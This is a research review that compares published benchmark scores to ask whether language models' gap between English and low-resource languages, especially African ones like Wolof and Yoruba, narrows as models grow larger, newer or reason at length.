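The table gives accuracy in percent when the prompt contains no solved examples. The researchers tried five wordings of the prompt, and these scores come from the best or nearly the best one for each model. All the models are instruction-tuned. Aya-101, from Cohere, is built on mT5, like mT0, but tuned on 101 languages.

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba | Wolof | Average of 16 | Gap in points | Corrected ratio |
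|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7B | 33.8 | 27.2 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 9.7 | below 0 |
| mT0 13B | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 24.8 | 27.9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| Aya-101 13B | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 25.2 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 39.2 | 33.6 | 32.4 | 26.8 | 31.1 | 31.7 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.4 | 55.8 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 0.28 |
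| Gemma 2 9B | 69.8 | 48.9 | 37.9 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 35.4 | 34.4 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.6 | 56.0 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 30.4 | 39.9 | 35.7 | 0.29 |

The three oldest designs have the smallest gaps because they do badly in every language. BLOOMZ scores only about 9 points above chance in English and at chance in the African languages, although its pretraining text included most of them.

From 8B to 70B, Llama 3.1 gained 13.6 points in English and an average of 8.3 in the African languages, so the gap widened by 5.3 points. The corrected ratio also rose, from 0.16 to 0.28. The larger model could use a bigger share of its English knowledge in African languages, but it also had more of that knowledge.

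The averages combine languages with different gains. Llama 3.1 gained 16.6 points in Swahili, slightly more than in English, but 4.8 in Wolof. Gemma 2 gained 7.1 in Swahili and 1.7 in Wolof. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so Llama's larger gain in Swahili than in English isn't reliable, and both models' gains in Wolof may be noise. The 11.8-point difference between Llama's gains in Swahili and Wolof is probably not noise.

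IrokoBench also includes school arithmetic problems, where guessing helps little because the model must write the answer as a number. Llama 3.1's score rose from 56.8% to 86.8% in English and from 7.2% to 24.6% in the African languages. The gap widened from 49.6 to 62.2 points, but the ratio of the African-language score to the English score rose from 0.13 to 0.28, almost exactly as the corrected ratio did for the exam.

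A gap can also narrow because English scores fall. LLaMaX is Llama 3 8B with continued pretraining on about 100 languages, including 13 of the languages in IrokoBench. It averages 29.3% in the African languages, only 1.2 points above Llama 3 8B, but scores 47.2% in English, more than 8 points below Llama 3 8B. The gap fell from 27.3 to 17.9 points, mostly because the English score fell. The two models also had different instruction tuning, which may explain part of the drop in English.

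Some of the remaining gap depends on the test. Models may have memorized some of the English questions. Five solved examples in the prompt raised the average score in African languages by 7.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 4.9 for Gemma 2 27B, so the scores without examples understate what these models can do.

The gap also depends on the subject. On elementary mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 75.1% in the African languages, 13 points below its English score. On microeconomics it scored 54.3%, about 44 points below its English score of 98%. Numbers look much the same in any language, but an economics question depends on terms that may never have appeared in a model's training data in Luganda or Twi.

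### What translation into English recovers

If larger models had largely overcome the language problem, translating the questions into English should help them less than it helps smaller ones. Adelani and colleagues translated the African-language versions back into English with the 3.3B NLLB model and retested the models. The scores are averages over the 16 languages.

| Model | Original language | Translated into English | Change |
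|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7B | 24.1 | 27.9 | +3.8 |
| mT0 13B | 27.9 | 28.4 | +0.5 |
| Aya-101 13B | 29.7 | 31.1 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1 | 41.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4 | 51.3 | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.4 | 44.7 | +9.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.9 | 48.8 | +8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 54.1 | −5.9 |

Translation helped the large Llama and Gemma models about as much as the small ones, so there is no sign here that the larger models had less trouble with the languages. Llama 3.1 8B with a small translation model even scored slightly higher than the 70B model without one, though the 70B model is about nine times as large.

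GPT-4o did worse on questions translated by NLLB than on the originals, presumably because it handled the original languages better than NLLB could translate them. Its gap to English was still 27.4 points.

Translation helped more when it was more accurate. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 34.2% to 55.4% in Xhosa but only from 31.6% to 32.8% in Wolof, which NLLB translates poorly. Even in French, translation lowered the model's score by 2 points. After translation, Llama 3.1 70B still scored 25 points below its English result, but that gap includes the effects of translation mistakes and any errors in the African-language versions. Language therefore probably accounts for more of the original gap than the 12 points gained through translation.

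### Size within newer families

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a harder parallel exam with 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with ten answer options, so random guessing would score about 10%. Global MMLU mixes human and machine translation, while MMLU-ProX uses one procedure throughout. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each question, then reviewed and revised its translation, and a second company's model checked the result. Professional translators then graded samples in 15 languages. They gave Yoruba 4.06 out of 5 for accuracy and Korean 4.90, so slightly worse translations in some languages may add a little to the gap.

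Each prompt included five solved examples, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table averages the published scores over six Western European languages (including English), six South Asian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Telugu, Marathi and Nepali) and four African languages (Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof).

| Family | Size | English | Western European | South Asian | African |
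|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 40.8 | 36.7 | 24.4 | 11.9 |
| | 27B | 66.5 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 33.7 |
| | *gain* | *25.7* | *26.9* | *32.2* | *21.8* |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 45.2 | 33.6 | 17.4 | 6.6 |
| | 70B | 62.1 | 58.4 | 46.0 | 29.8 |
| | *gain* | *16.9* | *24.8* | *28.6* | *23.2* |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 57.5 | 49.6 | 28.7 | 17.1 |
| | 72B | 70.3 | 67.5 | 56.1 | 30.7 |
| | *gain* | *12.8* | *17.9* | *27.4* | *13.6* |
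| Qwen3 | 4B | 59.2 | 55.1 | 33.6 | 9.9 |
| | 32B | 71.8 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 29.0 |
| | *gain* | *12.6* | *14.1* | *24.8* | *19.1* |

The South Asian languages gained the most from larger models in all four families. Their gap to the Western European languages fell from 12 to 7 points in Gemma 3 and from 21 to 11 in Qwen3. A ceiling on English scores can't fully explain this, because the gap also narrowed when measured in odds. After correcting for guessing, the odds of a right answer in Gemma 3 were about 2.2 times as high in the Western European languages as in the South Asian ones at 4B, and 1.4 times as high at 27B.

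As models grew, the African languages gained less than the Western European average in three of the four model families, but more than English in three. Their scores also rose as a share of the English scores in every family. Even so, the largest models scored 32 to 43 points lower in the African languages than in English, so no family came close to equal performance.

Within Gemma 3, the African languages split much as they did on AfriMMLU.

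| Language | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gap to English at 4B | Gap to English at 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 18.0 | 52.8 | 22.8 | 13.7 |
| Zulu | 9.8 | 40.7 | 31.0 | 25.8 |
| Yoruba | 12.7 | 32.4 | 28.1 | 34.1 |
| Wolof | 7.0 | 8.8 | 33.8 | 57.7 |

The order roughly follows the amount of text in each language, with Swahili having the most of the four and Wolof by far the least. But Zulu and Yoruba have nearly equal amounts in the web collection that Adelani and colleagues used, and only Zulu of the two moved closer to English. Zulu may benefit from related languages, since it belongs to the same branch as Swahili and is very close to Xhosa.

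Models now handle Indonesian and Arabic, the languages of the 2023 and 2024 exams, like high-resource languages. Between the 4B and 32B Qwen3 models, the gap with English fell from 6.3 to 3.3 points for Indonesian and from 14.7 to 6.9 for Arabic.

### Scores below chance

Some of the apparent gains from size come from larger models giving a usable answer more often. Qwen3 8B scored 1.3% in Wolof and 1.6% in Zulu, where random guessing would give about 10%. Misunderstanding the questions could hardly lower scores that far, so the model must have failed to produce a usable answer letter in most of its replies.

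The 4B Qwen3 model scored 5.6% in Wolof and 9.0% in Zulu, higher than the 8B model in both languages. Scores therefore appear to fall and then rise sharply as the models grow, reaching 26.1% in Wolof at 32B. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum size to be useful in some African languages. The evidence for such a threshold is weak, because the same 8B model scored 19.9% in Wolof and 14.2% in Zulu when allowed to reason at length in its "thinking" mode.

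Solved examples had a similarly large effect. Qwen3 32B scored 26% in Wolof with five examples and would have scored only about 2% without them. The same examples also helped in Russian, a high-resource language, raising the model's score from about 25% to 68%. Comparing languages without examples would have mostly shown in which languages the model failed to follow the answer format.

A model may score 26% in Wolof without understanding much of the language. The translators left formulas and computer code unchanged, so a model could answer some science questions from those alone. Several unrelated models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B, scored between 26% and 28%, which would make sense if they were all solving the same kind of question.

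### Newer releases of the same size

Developers tend to release larger and newer models at the same time, so the effects of size and newness are easy to confuse. Comparing models of about the same size from successive releases separates these effects. The table gives the change in points on MMLU-ProX.

| Older and newer model | Western European | South Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B | +4.5 | +7.1 | +5.9 |
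| Qwen2.5 32B to Qwen3 32B | +3.7 | +11.0 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | +10.2 | +10.9 | −12.6 |

Scores again improved the most in the South Asian languages. In the African languages, they improved only modestly in the two larger pairs and fell sharply in the smallest, where Qwen3 8B often gave no usable answer. Meta's newer Llama 4 Scout also didn't narrow the gap. It scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B in the Western European languages (64.8% against 62.9%) and lower in the South Asian ones (45.0% against 53.2%).

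A newer model can also score higher with fewer parameters. Gemma 3 27B outscored Llama 3.1 70B in all three groups, by more than 10 points in the South Asian languages. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on text in over 140 languages, while Llama 3.1 officially supports eight.

In some comparisons, reasoning narrowed the gap more than size or release date did. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same number of parameters, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length. Both scored about 80% in English. In the four African languages, V3 averaged 53.0% and R1 64.5%, so the gap to English was 27 points for V3 and 15 for R1. Qwen3 4B's thinking mode raised its scores by 8 points in the Western European languages, 20 in the South Asian ones and 11 in the African ones.

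R1's English score did not improve, which suggests a ceiling. GPT-4.1 and the largest Qwen3 model in thinking mode also scored about 80%, and some of the remaining questions may be faulty or ambiguous. R1 may therefore have improved in English in ways that this exam couldn't detect. Its gains in Swahili and Zulu are still real for people who use those languages.

### Grammar instead of exam questions

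An exam score depends on knowledge of the language, knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer in the required format. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested only knowledge of the language, using MultiBLiMP, a collection of 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one word form, as in "the points system acts" and "the points system act". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%.

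They sorted the languages by their number of tokens in Common Crawl. The table gives the average accuracy of base models in each group.

| Model | Size | At most 10 million | 10 million to 1 billion | 1 to 100 billion | Over 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 66.7 | 86.6 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 68.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3 | 30B (3B active) | 63.3 | 81.1 | 93.2 | 97.0 |
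| Qwen3.5 | 35B (3B active) | 66.3 | 86.4 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 65.0 | 82.9 | 91.9 | 97.1 |
| Tiny Aya | 3.35B | 62.1 | 74.1 | 88.0 | 97.6 |

Gemma 3 27B scored 32 points lower on the languages with the least text than on those with the most. The lowest group includes extinct languages such as Hittite and Gothic, and every language counts equally, so Tupinambá, with 9 pairs, has as much weight as Church Slavonic, with 4,166. Few people need a model that can write Hittite, so the average overstates the problem for living languages.

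Results for single languages with enough pairs are more informative. This table compares the smallest and largest base models of Gemma 3.

| Language | Tokens in Common Crawl | 1B | 27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 100 billion | 98.7 | 99.2 | +0.5 |
| Estonian | 1 to 100 billion | 76.7 | 94.6 | +17.9 |
| Northern Kurdish | 10 million to 1 billion | 71.0 | 91.2 | +20.2 |
| Northern Sami | 10 million to 1 billion | 66.1 | 74.1 | +8.0 |
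| Erzya | at most 10 million | 56.5 | 51.7 | −4.8 |

Languages in the middle gained the most, as they did on MMLU-ProX. English had no room to improve, and Estonian and Northern Kurdish nearly caught up with it. In Erzya, a language of the Volga region in Russia, even the 27B model did no better than guessing. The 4.8-point drop in Erzya is about one and a half standard errors and probably means nothing.

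Gemma 3's accuracy was about 6 points higher for each tenfold increase in the amount of text across languages. That is roughly comparable to, though slightly less than, the 6.8 points gained on average over all 101 languages by making the model 27 times larger. Languages with more text also differ in other ways, such as similarity to English, so the amount of text may not account for all 6 points.

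Cohere designed Tiny Aya, a small model, for balanced coverage of more than 70 languages, which seems to have helped it in those languages but done little for the others. It scored 91.5% in Estonian, above Gemma 3 4B (88.5%), but only 66.1% in Armenian, where even Gemma 3 1B scored 93.7%. Averaged over all 101 languages, it scored slightly below Gemma 3 1B.

Instruction tuning and other post-training lowered the scores, especially in languages with little text. Chen and Jumelet measured the loss as a share of the base model's accuracy above chance. At 1B, Gemma 3 lost 23% in the best-resourced group and 36% in the least-resourced group. At 27B, it lost 7% and 21%. Larger models lost less, but the least-resourced group's loss rose from about 1.6 times the best-resourced group's at 1B to about three times at 27B. The comparison is slightly unfair to the tuned models because they saw each sentence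 in a chat format.

How much size appears to help depends on how researchers test the models. When Chen and Jumelet compared the probabilities that the tuned Gemma 3 models gave to two sentences, scores rose from 68.0% at 1B to 79.5% at 27B. When they instead numbered the two sentences and asked the models which was correct, scores rose from 54.7% to 74.0%. The sentences were the same in both tests, so part of the larger gain must come from the larger models following the instruction better.

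High scores on this test also don't guarantee much understanding. In Wolof, Qwen3 scored 83.8% at 0.6B and 84.0% at 30B, and Gemma 3 27B scored 84.5% although it did no better than chance on the Wolof exam. A 0.6B model can hardly be proficient in Wolof, so it probably scores well by favoring the more common word form. The test covers only subject-verb agreement, a small part of grammar.

### Translation and harder grammar

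*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on newer releases. Its authors work at RWS TrainAI, part of a language-services company. The paper tests 53 models in 30 languages, including Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. In one task, round-trip translation, a model translates an English text into another language and back into English. Three language models from different companies then judge how much of the meaning survived. They compare two English texts, so the judging doesn't require any ability in the other language.

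Translation scores rose with the amount of text available in each language, with a correlation of 0.86 between the scores and the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. Low-resource languages scored much lower, but the gap shrank with successive model releases. Many of the newest models are closed and their sizes are undisclosed, so this trend can't show whether the improvement came from more parameters, more text or better training.

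Round-trip translation has a known weakness. A faithful final text doesn't prove that the translation in the middle was good, because a model could produce clumsy, word-for-word Fijian that it can still turn back into English. But later work found that round-trip quality correlates with human ratings of one-way translation. Burkert and colleagues also checked their judges against professional annotators. Skorobogat and colleagues independently proposed round-trip translation in 2026, arguing that translated knowledge exams don't measure how well a model knows a language.

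The other task in M-GATE is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences around rules that don't exist in English, such as Finnish vowel harmony, which determines the vowels a suffix may contain. The best model reached a correlation of only 0.36 with the right answers, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models erred by accepting faulty sentences. The low scores show that a model can translate a language competently and still miss errors that a native speaker would notice. They don't mean that these models get most grammar wrong, because the linguists kept the items that were hardest for leading models.

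### Is the gap closing?

The best evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from languages in the middle of the range. Hindi, Bengali, Swahili, Estonian and Northern Kurdish all moved closer to English as models grew, on tests that use the same questions in each language or measure grammar directly. Among the 36 models in *MMLU-ProX*, the highest score in Indonesian (81.3%) was level with the highest in French and slightly above the highest in English (80.7%). Newer releases and reasoning also raised scores in many languages without any increase in model size, and the translation results suggest that these gains have continued into 2026.

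The argument that the gap persists is based on the languages with the least text. By the same measure, the best scores were 58.6% in Wolof and 57.0% in Yoruba, more than 20 points below English. DeepSeek-R1 achieved those scores with 671B parameters, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to a lack of size. Newer generations of Gemma and Qwen improved by only 2 to 3 points on grammar in the lowest group of languages, where accuracy was still below 70%.

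The evidence that the gap narrows is stronger for languages with many speakers, because both exams and grammar tests support it and the gains are too large to be explained by English scores nearing their maximum. The evidence is weaker for languages like Wolof, where much of the improvement in exam scores may come from models learning to respond with an answer letter. But the exam scores date from spring 2025, and the newest models may well do better in these languages too.
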